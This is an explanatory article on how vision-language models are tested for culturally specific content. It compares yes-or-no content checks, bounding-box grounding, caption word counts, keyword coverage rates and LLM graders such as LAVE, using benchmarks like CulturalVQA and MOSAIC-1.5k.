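# Measuring cultural grounding in vision-language models: yes-or-no checks for culturally specific content, and what they miss about bias and representation

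## Culture, grounding and reference answers in the testing of vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. In a common design, one part converts patches of the image into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and the language model then writes an answer from those tokens and the user's words. People use VLMs to describe photographs (captioning) and to answer questions about them (visual question answering). Researchers test whether VLMs recognise content that belongs to particular cultures, such as festivals, dishes, garments and rituals. Many of these tests produce a yes-or-no score. The scorer checks the model's output for a culture-specific element, which is a name, object, practice or meaning tied to a particular cultural group, and records 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent.

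### Building a test item

A cultural test item has three parts: an image, a request (a question or an instruction to write a caption) and a reference, which is the human-written answer, caption or label that the scorer compares with the output. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) describe CulturalVQA, a set of 2,378 questions about 2,328 images from 11 countries. They started from CANDLE, a large collection of statements about cultural practices, and gathered images from the web pages behind those statements. Annotators from each culture then wrote questions that a member of the culture could answer easily and an outsider would find hard. They skipped almost 20% of the images they saw because they found them irrelevant or did not recognise them. Finally, annotators wrote between one and five reference answers for each question.

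The instructions for that last step largely determine which answers count as correct. Annotators were told to use English for universal things such as cats and apples, but local names for dishes and festivals, such as "naan" instead of "Indian bread". They were also told to be as precise as possible, writing "oolong tea" instead of "tea", for example. The resulting references average 1.73 words. One item pairs an image of a woman making Ethiopian coffee with a question about what instrument she is using, and the reference is "jebena". A model that answered "a clay coffee pot" would describe the object correctly without matching the reference.

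Captions leave the model more freedom, so the wording of the prompt matters more. If the prompt only requests a description of a photo, the caption may omit a festival's name even when the model could have supplied it. Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) address this in *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, their paper on SEA-VL, a collection of Southeast Asian images. Their prompt instructs the model to name cultural items such as dishes, traditions and landmarks if they appear.

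### One photograph and six answers

*Rice-VL* (Pranav, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, includes three models' answers to questions about a photograph of a street procession. The procession is for Thaipusam, a Hindu festival that Tamil communities in particular observe, in which devotees carry decorated structures through the streets. The researchers asked what the image depicted and which countries it might be associated with. The reference answer is the Thaipusam festival, associated with Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia.

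Claude 3 Opus, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, described a vibrant street festival or parade with colourful traditional costumes, possibly a religious celebration. This description is accurate but would fit many festivals. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the same year, gave a culturally specific but wrong answer, naming Carnival and placing it in Brazil, Trinidad and Tobago and Colombia. The third model, Qwen-VL 2.5, described a traditional dance of indigenous communities, which is the wrong event in roughly the right region. The researchers then added a sentence to the request saying that the image was associated with Southeast Asia. With this addition, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o both named Thaipusam and connected it with Tamil Hindus, while Qwen-VL 2.5 still described a dance, this time an Indonesian one.

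Other work also finds generic and wrongly specific answers. *The Power of Many* (2024), a paper on captions for images from China, India and Romania, reports that the model LLaVA-13b vaguely described a "festive atmosphere" in an Indian image and linked its bells to Christmas.

### The content check

A content check turns such answers into numbers. For item *i*, let *yᵢ* be the model's output and *Aᵢ* the set of accepted forms of the expected element. The item score is

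$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ contains a member of } A_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the hit rate over *N* items is the mean of the item scores:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

With "Thaipusam" as the expected element, all three answers to the first request score 0, a hit rate of zero. The three answers to the request with the regional hint score 1, 1 and 0, a hit rate of two thirds. Six answers about one photograph only illustrate the arithmetic, but they show that a score depends on the request as well as the model.

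The definition discards much of the information in an answer. The vague answer and the Carnival answer both score 0, although only the second would mislead a user. Qwen-VL 2.5 gets no credit for the region. If the expected element is present, errors elsewhere in the answer do not lower the score. GPT-4o's second answer lists Malaysia, Singapore and India, where the reference has Indonesia in place of India. This difference does not affect a check for "Thaipusam". A check for "Indonesia" would record a miss, even though many Tamils in India celebrate the festival, so choosing the expected element is part of designing the test.

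A content check also needs a rule for deciding whether an answer contains the element. A program can search for a string, but the accepted forms must then include variant spellings such as "Thaipoosam". Or a person or an automated grader (a language model or VLM that scores another model's output) can judge whether the answer expresses the element in any wording. The Cultural Awareness Score in *How Culturally Aware are Vision-Language Models?* (Burda-Lassen, Chadha and colleagues, 2024) is a content check judged by people.

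### Yes-or-no questions, bounding boxes and graded ratings

"Yes-or-no" can describe the question as well as the score. A researcher might show the procession and ask, "Is this Thaipusam?" The model only has to accept or reject the name in the question, and on a balanced set, random guessing is right half the time. In a content check on free text, the model has to produce the name itself, and a random guess almost never succeeds. CROPE, a 2025 benchmark on culture-specific concepts, uses yes-or-no questions. Multiple-choice tests have a related weakness because their results depend partly on how hard the wrong options are. Awal and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring open questions.

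The word "grounding" causes more confusion. In computer vision it usually means locating something. The model receives an image and a phrase, and returns the coordinates of a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the matching region. Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *From Local Concepts to Universals*, made this one of the two tasks in their benchmark GlobalRG. They paid annotators from 15 cultures to find photographs of local things, such as the molinillo, a Mexican whisk, and to draw a box around each one. To keep the task from being trivial, they retained only images in which the box covered less than 30% of the picture and an object detector found at least three objects. This left 591 images. They scored each predicted box *R* against the annotator's box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

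$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap R_{\text{gold}}|}{|R \cup R_{\text{gold}}|}$$

A prediction counted as correct if its IoU was above 0.5. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half would fail, because their IoU is only one third. When a second person drew the box independently, average agreement ranged from 0.80 for Vietnam to 0.95 for Poland, well above the threshold.

Models did much worse, and the most accurate of the five that Bhatia and colleagues tested, Grounding DINO, a system designed for locating objects, averaged 47.99%. Averaged over models, accuracy was 64.61% for North America, 46.99% for Latin America and 44.49% for Europe, while the general-purpose models scored between 18.75% and 27.5% on Southeast Asia. The North American figure rests on 26 images, all from Canada, so a single image moves a model's score there by almost four points, but the gap with Southeast Asia is too large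 for a few images to explain. Some errors suggest that the models had not learned the word at all. Asked to locate the bayong, a Filipino bag, they often drew the box around people, and for the ogene, a double bell from Nigeria, some boxed a person's arm.

In GlobalRG, the model starts with an object's name and has to find the object, which is the reverse of a content check. A model could succeed at one task and fail at the other. But the 0.5 threshold turns each prediction into a 1 or a 0, so the reported accuracy looks just like a hit rate, and readers have to check which of the two a paper means.

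Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025), in *CAIRE*, replace the yes-or-no score with a rating from 1 to 5 of how relevant an image is to a given culture. They object to binary labels because different groups share many cultural elements to varying extents. In their data, azulejos, a type of decorative tile, are labelled with Portugal, Spain, Brazil, Morocco and Mexico. Their method matches the image to an entry in a knowledge base (a step they also call grounding), retrieves the corresponding Wikipedia text and has a language model or VLM rate each culture separately. The ratings correlated with those of people from ten countries at 0.66 for natural images and 0.56 for images from an image generator. The method cannot replace a content check because it rates images, not model answers. But the objection to binary labels also applies to reference answers, since a single expected country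 would fit Thaipusam badly.

*ExCAM* (Leiter, Song and colleagues, 2026), which deals with text-only models, deducts one point for each minor cultural error in a text and five for each major one. A sweeping claim, such as that no Germans like schnitzel, lowers the score, but a content check would miss it unless the claim displaced the expected element.

*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) uses "grounded" more broadly still, to include evaluation in which communities help to write and validate the tests. For a content check, cultural grounding means only tying an answer to the culture-specific element that the image shows.

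### Proxies for culture

None of these tests measures culture directly. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed more than 90 papers on text-only language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. They used proxies instead, concrete things that stand in for culture. Demographic proxies identify the group. Region was the most common, in 37 of 90 papers, followed by language in 35, with 17 using both. Semantic proxies identify an area of life, such as food and drink, kinship or social etiquette. Coverage of these areas was uneven, with 25 of the 55 papers that used a semantic proxy looking only at emotions and values. A study normally combines the two types, for example by testing a model's knowledge of one country's festivals.

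Work on images follows the same pattern with a different emphasis. CulturalVQA uses country as its demographic proxy, and food accounts for 37.3% of its questions, ahead of traditions (26.1%) and rituals (18%). Country is a convenient label because researchers can easily sort annotators and images by it, but it is coarse. Thaipusam, for example, belongs to a religious and linguistic community that is a minority in both Malaysia and Singapore, yet a correct answer about the procession photograph would count as knowledge of a country.

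Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory*, add that image benchmarks often reduce culture to its coarsest layer, naming entities. They draw on the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who distinguished three levels of reading an image. Applied to the procession, the first level is a literal description (a crowd, costumes, large decorated structures), the second is recognizing the event as Thaipusam, and the third is interpreting what carrying the structures means to the devotees and how it fits their view of the world. A check for the festival's name tests the second level. The formula also allows references that go further, and CulturalVQA includes some, such as "chief" for a question about what the feathers on a man's head mean. However, a reference of one or two words can capture only a limited part of the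 third level.

Cultural knowledge is information about a group's practices, objects and meanings, such as the name of a festival. Cultural competence is the wider ability to recognise, interpret and respond suitably to cultural content. Cultural bias is a systematic difference in how a system serves or portrays cultural groups. It includes unequal accuracy, stereotyping and erasure, in which a system omits a group's culture or treats it generically.

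A hit rate most directly measures knowledge. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) criticises evaluations that treat "culture as trivia", because factual questions leave out the patterns of interaction and expectations about behaviour that cultural competence involves. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) study text-only models in user-facing tasks and also argue that evaluating competence requires participatory methods.

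### Captions for blind and visually impaired people

Some users depend on captions that name things, even though naming may be a coarse layer of culture. Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, surveyed 60 people with visual impairments about the captions they wanted. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated cultural information at 4.1 for helpfulness and 3.9 for importance. They also tended to prefer short captions. A specific name suits both preferences, since the name of a dish can replace a list of its visible ingredients.

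The researchers then used VizWiz, an existing dataset of photographs that blind people took and submitted with questions. They asked 165 annotators to search it for images related to their own cultural backgrounds, and kept an image only if at least two people agreed on it. This left 324 images from 60 cultures, with 648 new captions. More than 96% of the annotators proposed a cultural revision of the original caption. This suggests that the original captions routinely left out cultural content, although the annotators had searched for images where it mattered.

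Six models from 2023 and 2024 captioned the images, once with a plain request and once with a request for cultural information. For a random sample of 100 images, human raters judged the captions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro accurate more than 90% of the time, but judged more than half of the captions from two older models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, inaccurate. The raters still preferred the human-written cultural captions to those of every model. The researchers had asked the raters, as stand-ins for the intended users, to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired friend.

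For four of the six models, raters preferred the captions that followed the cultural request. Some of the added text was padding, however, such as "hinting at the drink's cultural origin", which does not name the origin. The stronger models identified many foods and drinks, including matcha, mochi and the Indian papad. They had the most trouble with foreign currencies, historical figures and paintings. They confused Bahraini, Jordanian and Egyptian banknotes, a costly mistake for someone who cannot see the money.

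Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4V, inside Be My Eyes, an app that describes surroundings to blind users. The model described a döner kebab stand as a chef beside a large piece of meat on a vertical rotisserie, and sambar, a Tamil stew of lentils and vegetables, as a soup with vegetables "and possibly meats". If it had named the sambar, a vegetarian user would have known that the dish was probably safe to eat.

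## Yes-or-no scores and word counts for image captions

A caption that calls sambar a vegetable soup describes what is in the bowl but omits the cultural information. Burda-Lassen and colleagues designed the Cultural Awareness Score (CAS) to separate such captions from ones that include it. People assign the score by reading each caption, which is slow, so other researchers have replaced the readers with a program that counts words from a list of cultural terms.

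### The Cultural Awareness Score

The dataset behind the score, MOSAIC-1.5k, contains 1,500 images from Wikipedia, Wikimedia, Pixabay, Kaggle and Symbolikon, an online library of ancient symbols. Some are photographs of dancers, many performing Indian classical dances such as Kathakali and Odissi. Others are photographs or drawings of cultural concepts, such as the Daruma doll, the maypole and the sphinx. The rest are signs and symbols, mostly simple vector icons. The researchers aimed for one to ten images of each concept.

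Each image has a one-sentence reference, since captions are usually short. The reference for the omamori translates the word as an amulet or good luck charm and gives the Japanese word it comes from. A single sentence leaves no room to explain who carries an omamori or on what occasion.

GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo then captioned the images. The prompt for the first three requested one short sentence and added, "Include culturally important information in the image caption." OpenFlamingo generated captions without these instructions, which puts it at a disadvantage.

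The researchers judged each caption on three conditions. The caption must identify the cultural element accurately (*a*), show an understanding of what it means (*m*) and treat the culture with sensitivity (*r*). If each condition is 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not, the score of caption *i* is

$$\text{CAS}_i = a_i \times m_i \times r_i$$

so a single failure makes the whole score 0. A model's overall CAS is its hit rate, expressed as a percentage.

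Gemini Pro Vision scored highest in 2024, at 36%, followed by GPT-4V at 28%, LLaVA at 13% and OpenFlamingo at 8%. (In the text of the May 2024 preprint, Gemini's score is 35%.) With 1,500 images, the margin of sampling error for Gemini's score is about two and a half points either way, or somewhat more because several images show the same concept. The gaps between Gemini, GPT-4V and LLaVA are larger than that. All four models are long out of date, so the scores are now useful mainly as a record of early results from this kind of testing.

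Scores varied widely by image type, with photographs of dancers scoring highest and vector icons lowest. Gemini's rate of hallucination, or invented content, was 6% for dance images, 12% for cultural concepts and 28% for symbols. Gemini repeated some inventions word for word, using the same sentence about Inuit throat singing to caption separate images in all three categories.

### Different captions with the same score

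Readers can compare the definition with its use in the examples that Burda-Lassen and colleagues print. One image shows a ceramic tile of a woman with a cornucopia, or horn of plenty, which according to the reference represents abundance, wealth and prosperity. Gemini's caption described the woman's hair and dress and said she was holding a cornucopia full of fruit and vegetables, and it scored 1. GPT-4V's caption described a serene figure surrounded by symbols of "abundance and fertility", but it scored 0 because the word "cornucopia" was missing.

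The researchers acknowledge that neither caption explained the concept. Under the condition about meaning, both should arguably have failed, though GPT-4V's caption came closer to passing. For this image, the raters in effect checked whether each caption contained a particular word, which a program could have done.

Very different captions can all score 0, as with the omamori image. OpenFlamingo captioned it as printable gift tags, LLaVA as a blank tag with a red ribbon, and GPT-4V as a Japanese decorative knot on a gift tag. Gemini identified it as an ofuda, a paper talisman that people use in Shinto rituals. All four captions scored 0, although Gemini's named a closely related object from the right country.

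A separate Correctness Score, also 1 or 0, recovers some of this information. Two of the images are drawings of the Bowen knot, a looped heraldic emblem. For the drawing with bold lines, Gemini wrote about the ankh, an Egyptian symbol of life, and scored 0 on both measures. For the drawing with light lines, it named the Command key on Apple computers, whose symbol has the same shape, and scored 1 for correctness and 0 for CAS. Together, the two scores distinguish a false caption from one that is true but generic, which the CAS percentage alone cannot do.

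The yes-or-no score also doesn't distinguish a bad caption from no caption. About 55% of GPT-4V's captions failed, a figure that includes both refusals and hallucinated captions. Failures were especially common for signs and symbols. In one case, the model declined because the picture was a generic icon and not a photograph. In another, it replied that the image was completely black. Black icons on a transparent background can turn into black rectangles when software converts the file, so some of these failures may come from file conversion and have nothing to do with culture. GPT-4V's score of 28% is therefore a poor guide to how many of the symbols it knew.

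A score of 0 could also mean that a caption was offensive. A caption that named a dance correctly but mocked the dancers would fail on sensitivity and get the same 0 as a polite caption that didn't name the dance.

The references also changed during the study. For an image of Kathakali, some models wrote fuller captions than the researchers had, so the researchers added more cultural detail to their reference. This probably improved the reference, but it also means that the captions being tested influenced the standard. A later model may get credit for including details that GPT-4V or Gemini had mentioned.

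The researchers reviewed all of the roughly 6,000 captions that the four models produced, but they report no measure of agreement between raters, so it is unclear how far other raters would make the same judgements. The cornucopia case suggests that raters could disagree, since one who accepted the meaning in place of the name would have reversed both scores. The researchers propose training a classifier on their labels to score new captions, but it would also learn any inconsistencies in those labels.

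### Culture Noise Rate

Scoring captions with a word list avoids disagreement between raters, because the same caption always gets the same score. *CIC* (Yun and Kim, 2024) introduced one such measure to test a system that adds cultural detail to ordinary captions. In this system, BLIP-2 first captions the image, and ChatGPT picks out the words in the caption that relate to architecture, people, food and drink, dance and music, or religion. For each category that appears, BLIP-2 answers a prepared question about the image, such as what style a building has. ChatGPT then rewrites the caption, with instructions to use all of the answers.

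To score the result, they divide the number of cultural words by the number of all words:

$$\text{CNR}(y) = 100 \times \frac{\text{cultural words in } y}{\text{all words in } y}$$

This measure is called the Culture Noise Rate (CNR), although a higher rate is supposed to be better. A word counts as cultural if it is on a list derived from CANDLE, the collection of cultural statements that was also the starting point for CulturalVQA.

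CIC's captions for 329 images from four world regions had a rate of 17.1, compared with 1.4 to 1.5 for three ordinary captioning models. BLIP-2 scored 0 on the African images because its captions for them contained no words from the list. A word count detects this kind of fault well. It takes seconds to run, needs no reference caption, and lets anyone check which words produced the score.

Yun and Kim also surveyed 45 people with a good understanding of the cultures concerned. Each saw ten images and chose which of four captions best described the cultural content. CIC's captions received the most votes in every region, so people and the word count agreed that the system added something. They did not agree on where it did best:

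| Images from | Culture Noise Rate of CIC's captions | Share of votes for CIC's captions |
|---|---|---|
| West | 8.5 | 62% |
| South Asia | 15.0 | 55% |
| Africa | 16.3 | 44% |
| East Asia | 19.0 | 43% |

People chose the captions less often in regions where the captions contained more cultural words. Four regions are too few to establish a trend, and the votes also depend on how good the competing captions were, such as those from BLIP-2, which did better in East Asia than elsewhere. Still, if the density of cultural words were a good guide to what people want from a caption, the two columns probably wouldn't run in opposite directions.

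One possible reason is that some of the added words were wrong. Yun and Kim state that they did not evaluate cultural correctness. Their method of choosing questions for BLIP-2 also favoured cultural wording over accuracy. When they asked about the architecture in an image labelled "Africa", they counted "kenya style" as a correct answer and "modern" as an incorrect one. The label did not specify a country, and many buildings in Africa are modern.

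### Counting unique cultural words

*The Power of Many* uses a count instead of a ratio. It introduces MosAIC, a captioning system unrelated to the MOSAIC-1.5k dataset. MosAIC runs several copies of the model LLaVA-13b. Three of them play curious people from China, India and Romania, who discuss an image over three rounds. A fourth copy supplies questions, and a fifth summarises the discussion as a caption.

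The resulting captions are long, and the researchers were concerned that a ratio would penalise them for that. They count distinct cultural words instead. If *V(y)* is the set of different words in caption *y* and *W* is the word list, then

$$U(y) = |V(y) \cap W|$$

The list contains the words behind the Culture Noise Rate, except occupations such as "attorney", and 700 new words that ChatGPT generated in 14 categories. The new words were added partly because the original list did not cover Romania. One native annotator per country confirmed that they fitted their categories.

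*The Power of Many* describes this count as "length-invariant", which is true only in the narrow sense that adding words not on the list leaves the count unchanged but lowers the ratio. Each new word from the list raises the count, and no added word lowers it, so a longer caption has more chances to score. The paper notes elsewhere that the score can range from 0 to the number of words in the caption.

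Three invented captions for the Thaipusam photograph show what raises the score on each measure. In this example, the list contains "Hindu", "Thaipusam" and "kavadi" (the structure devotees carry), and the general terms "traditional", "costumes", "carnival", "music", "dance", "festival", "heritage", "customs" and "food".

| Caption | Cultural words / all words | Culture Noise Rate | Unique cultural words | Check for "Thaipusam" |
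|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Hindu devotee carries a kavadi through the street during Thaipusam. | 3 / 11 | 27.3 | 3 | 1 |
| People in colourful traditional costumes fill the street for a carnival with music and dance, a festival that seems to reflect the heritage and customs of the local community, and the crowd looks happy as everyone enjoys the food together. | 9 / 40 | 22.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Traditional carnival costumes, music and dance. | 5 / 6 | 83.3 | 5 | 0 |

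The long caption gets the event wrong but has three times as many unique cultural words as the accurate one. The accurate caption has a slightly higher ratio, but only because the long one contains filler. Without the filler, the long caption would score higher on both measures. The content check is cruder than either, but it is the only one of the three that identifies the accurate caption by checking for the element that belongs to this image. A general list counts a cultural word equally for every image.

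Such loose terms are a reasonable assumption. *The Power of Many* prints captions with the cultural words in bold, and for a photograph of a blue city bus it bolds "bus", "public", "economy", "social" and "urban".

### More cultural words, fewer correct captions

MosAIC's captions averaged 26.01 unique cultural words, while those from a single copy of LLaVA-13b averaged about 14.5. Three annotators from each country also wrote captions for a sample of the images, and the highest-scoring annotators averaged 15.57. The detailed results list a score of 0.31 for human captions on one dataset, GeoDE, which looks like a copying error because it is also their score on a different measure. MosAIC's lead does not depend on that figure, since human captions averaged 14.99 and 13.10 on the other two datasets, compared with 24.88 and 28.95 for MosAIC.

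Three annotators also checked captions of 30 images per culture for errors in the description and the cultural information. They judged 94.5% of the human captions correct, 64.56% of LLaVA-13b's and 60.2% of MosAIC's. MosAIC, the system with the most cultural words, had the fewest correct captions, and its captions were wrong about seven times as often as the human ones. The researchers suspect that the copies of the model pick up and amplify one another's hallucinations.

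Changing the number of discussion rounds had a similar effect. With four rounds, the average count rose to about 31, and hallucinations also increased. In one example, the three-round caption linked a seeded loaf to Romanian baking. After four rounds, the caption identified the loaf as nian gao, a Chinese rice cake, and described it as a symbol of good luck and prosperity. Each of those extra details can add to the score.

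With two rounds, the system often just joined together the contributions from the three countries. One two-round caption described performers in costumes "from India, Romania, and China", while the three-round version recognised traditional Chinese costumes. The two-round captions still scored higher on that dataset, at 27.90 compared with 24.88. The researchers preferred three rounds as the best balance between richness and accuracy, a choice they could not have made from the count alone.

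*The Power of Many* attributes the models' lead over people to their exposure to diverse data and their lack of personal context, and concludes that models focus on culture while humans focus on correctness. The results support the claim about correctness, but the claim about culture is less secure because part of the word list came from ChatGPT. Words that ChatGPT associates with culture may match the vocabulary of other language models better than the plainer style of the human annotators, who wrote phrases like "a blue city bus stationed next to an apartment building".

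### Similarity scores and penalties for errors

Both papers also report CLIPScore, which does compare the caption with the image. It uses a model to turn the image and the text into lists of numbers, then calculates how similar the lists are. *The Power of Many* uses a version for longer texts. Mentioning anything that is not directly visible, such as a tradition or a value, tends to lower this score, even though it can raise the word count.

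CLIPScore also varies with the culture named in a caption. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) examined 732 captions written by people and swapped adjectives such as "African", "American" and "European". Scores were roughly 5% lower for captions with "African" than for matched captions with "American" or "European".

That is larger than some differences that researchers interpret as progress. CIC's overall CLIPScore of 0.7036 was about 3% above that of the best ordinary captioning model, but on African images it fell about 2% short. Yun and Kim attribute this shortfall to the weak BLIP-2 captions their system started from. If CIC's captions also named African countries or styles more often, the bias in the measure could have contributed.

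Similarity scores and word counts do not specifically penalise false cultural claims. Work on image generators suggests that this matters. In *Culture in Action* (2025), standard measures of how well an image matches its prompt correlated below 0.15 with people's ratings of cultural faithfulness. A combined measure that also penalised exaggerated and hallucinated content reached 0.42 or 0.47, depending on the underlying model. For text-only models, Leiter and colleagues describe the scoring methods in many free-text cultural tests as dated and propose replacing them with ExCAM, which finds and explains individual errors.

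### Dimension Coverage Rate

A more careful form of word matching starts from a list of topics that a good answer should cover. *VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to art criticism, where models write a whole critique of a work. The benchmark pairs 7,410 images with expert critiques from eight traditions, including Chinese, Islamic, Indian and Western art. It defines 25 to 30 topics, called dimensions, for each tradition. The 30 for Chinese art range from the colour palette to *qiyun shengdong*, or "spirit resonance", an ideal in Chinese painting theory.

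The dimensions fall into five levels that expand on Panofsky's three: visual perception, technique, symbolism, historical context and philosophical aesthetics. If *Dₖ* is the set of dimensions for culture *k*, and *Dₖᶜ* is the subset that a program detects in critique *c*, the Dimension Coverage Rate (DCR) is

$$\text{DCR}(c,k) = \frac{|D_k^c|}{|D_k|}$$

The program detects dimensions by keyword, using a dictionary of 847 synonyms and equivalents. For example, it accepts "light-dark contrast" for "chiaroscuro". A critique of a Chinese painting that touches on 18 of the 30 dimensions scores 60%. Each dimension counts once, so repeating a term does not raise the score. A term from another tradition counts only if it also appears in the dictionary for Chinese painting.

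Yu and colleagues checked how accurate the matching was, which was not done for the Culture Noise Rate or MosAIC's count. On 50 critiques, their rate correlated at 0.82 with the number of dimensions that human annotators found. Experts judged 78% of the detected dimensions to be genuine, so about four of the 18 hits in the example would be false. The score correlated only weakly with length (0.23). The program agreed with two other automated checks of meaning less often on symbolism, history and philosophy than it did overall.

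They also tested a text stuffed with keywords, which reached a coverage of only 31%. This is weak evidence that the metric resists keyword stuffing, because the score depends on which keywords they used. Under the formula, any text with one accepted keyword for every dimension scores 100%, whatever else it contains. A model trained on the dictionary would score much higher than 31%.

A richer dictionary also raises scores. In the main test, which covered seven traditions, five models scored between 58.2% and 72.4%. In a separate experiment on only Chinese and Western art, for which the dictionaries are most complete, four models scored between 98.5% and 100%, so the measure could barely distinguish them. Differences in dictionary coverage also make comparisons between traditions risky, because a low score may result from the model's limited knowledge of a tradition or from a dictionary with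 few synonyms for it.

A companion study by some of the same researchers, *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), compared keyword coverage with ratings of quality. Fifteen models wrote critiques, and an automated grader rated each one from 1 to 5 against an expert's critique. The researchers converted keyword coverage to the same scale and found an intraclass correlation of 0.02 between the two measures, on which 1 means identical scores and values near 0 mean the measures barely agree. Coverage averaged 0.85 points more than the grader's scores, but the size of this gap is doubtful because it assumes an average of 3.27 from the grader, while the coverage ratings that the study lists for the 15 models average about 4.0.

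The keyword measure had a correlation of 0.53 with human ratings of 450 critiques. The benchmark paper reported 0.82, but that figure compares the program's count of topics with a person's count, rather than with a person's opinion of the critique. Keywords can establish fairly well what a critique mentions, but they are a much weaker guide to its quality. DeepSeek-VL2, for example, reached 98.5% coverage in the experiment on Chinese and Western art but came last of the 15 models in the grader's ratings.

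In the benchmark paper, Yu and colleagues recommend DCR as a quick diagnostic check on whether critiques engage with a culture's concepts at all, and advise against using it to rank models. Their results support this. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were half a point apart on the smaller test set, with a margin of error of almost five points, and their order reversed on the full set. The differences between levels were much larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 89.2% of the dimensions for visual perception and technique but 58.1% of those for symbolism, history and philosophy, and the other four models dropped by 31 to 40 points. A developer can trace such a drop to the dimensions that the program did not find, then read those critiques to see whether the model left the topic out or used a word that the dictionary lacks.

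## Language models as graders of cultural content

A keyword program misses a correct answer whose wording is not in its dictionary. A language model can often recognise such an answer because it can judge whether two phrases mean the same thing, so several cultural benchmarks use language models as graders. Which answers pass depends partly on how the designers set up the grading, including what information the grader gets, which marks it can give and how those marks combine into a score.

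### Why exact string matching fails

For about eight years, researchers scored visual question answering mainly with VQA Accuracy, which is based on exact matches between a model's answer and the reference answers. This worked while researchers trained and tested each model on similar data, because the model learned to answer in the same short style as the references. Models without that training often phrase correct answers differently. Asked what was ironic about a photograph, one model answered "there is a boat on the street". The answer scored 0 because it didn't exactly match any of the references, which included "boat on land" and "boat is out of water".

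Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, examined 400 answers that human raters had accepted but that scored below 0.5. In 34% of these cases the question had several valid answers, in 28% the model gave more or less detail than the reference answers, and in 21% it used a synonym. Some cases fell into more than one category. In 8% the raters had accepted a wrong answer.

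Exact matching makes models look worse than they are. Of the 22,100 answers in the test set, it gave low scores to 3,601 (16%) that the raters had accepted, and high scores to only 379 that they had rejected.

Exact matching can also reject correct answers to cultural questions. One CulturalVQA item asks for the name of a Brazilian style of serving beef, and the reference answer is "rodízio de carne". A model that answered "rodizio" would fail an exact match, even though both terms name the same style.

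Similarity scores such as BERTScore do not solve this. BERTScore compares texts through numerical representations of their words, so it can recognise a paraphrase, but it can also give a high score to two phrases that differ in one crucial word, such as "the man on the left" and "the man on the right". In tests by Mañas and colleagues, its correlation with human ratings was 0.31, compared with 0.60 for exact matching.

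### How LAVE works

LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), the method that Mañas and colleagues proposed, leaves the comparison to a language model. It has four steps:

1. A program removes rare reference answers, meaning any that occur less than a quarter as often as the most common one.
2. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, eight worked examples, the question, the remaining references and the answer that needs a mark. It leaves out the image.
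3. The language model writes a short justification and then a rating: 1 for an incorrect answer, 2 for an ambiguous or incomplete one and 3 for a correct one.
4. The program converts the rating *r* into a score of 0, 0.5 or 1:

$$s = \frac{r-1}{2}$$

LAVE's worked examples show the grader how specific an answer must be. If the reference answer is "apple", the answer "fruit" gets a 1. If the reference answers are two, three or four people, "a few" gets a 2. If the reference answer is "horse statue", "horse" gets a 3. Anyone who adapts LAVE to cultural questions can make the standard stricter or looser by changing the examples or the instructions.

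To test LAVE, the researchers paid five people to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. The raters saw the image but not the references, which the grader used in place of the image. With GPT-3.5 as the grader, LAVE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for exact matching and 0.64 for the best of the other measures. The gain was larger when each question had only one reference. On one such dataset, the correlation for the model BLIP-2 rose from 0.41 to 0.60. This is encouraging for cultural benchmarks, which often have few references per question. But the raters all lived in the United States or Canada and the questions were about general images, so these results do not show how well LAVE grades answers about cultural content.

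The grader was sometimes too lenient. It accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" to a question about what the device does. Such errors matter most when a model is often wrong. For versions of BLIP, an older model that made more mistakes, exact matching did slightly better than LAVE in three of four tests. A grader could easily make the sink error with cultural questions too, for example by accepting "bread" as the name of a particular bread.

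Leaving out the image caused few problems. Mañas and colleagues needed it to judge only 12 of the 100 answers they examined, and adding a description of the image to the prompt barely changed the correlation between the language model's grades and human ratings. The reference answers already contain what their writers saw in the image, so the image mainly helps when those writers overlooked a valid answer.

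### LAVE in CulturalVQA

For CulturalVQA, Awal and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grader and rewrote the LAVE prompt. The new prompt tells GPT-4 to act as an "expert cultural anthropologist" and allows only two ratings: 1 for an answer that is incorrect, irrelevant or imprecise, and 2 for one that is both correct and precise. This makes LAVE a content check in which GPT-4 decides whether the answer expresses the expected element. If the reference is "jebena", "a clay coffee pot" should fail because it is correct but imprecise.

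The grader's judgements matched human judgements on 79% of GPT-4o's answers, 76% of those from the open model InternVL 1.5, and 73% of Gemini's. The 21% disagreement on GPT-4o's answers would put its score off by 21 points only if all the errors went in the same direction, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel each other out.

Some of the agreement is also due to chance. GPT-4o's average score was about 61%, and two raters who each accepted 61% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If people accepted answers at the same rate as the grader, 79% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.56, which is moderate.

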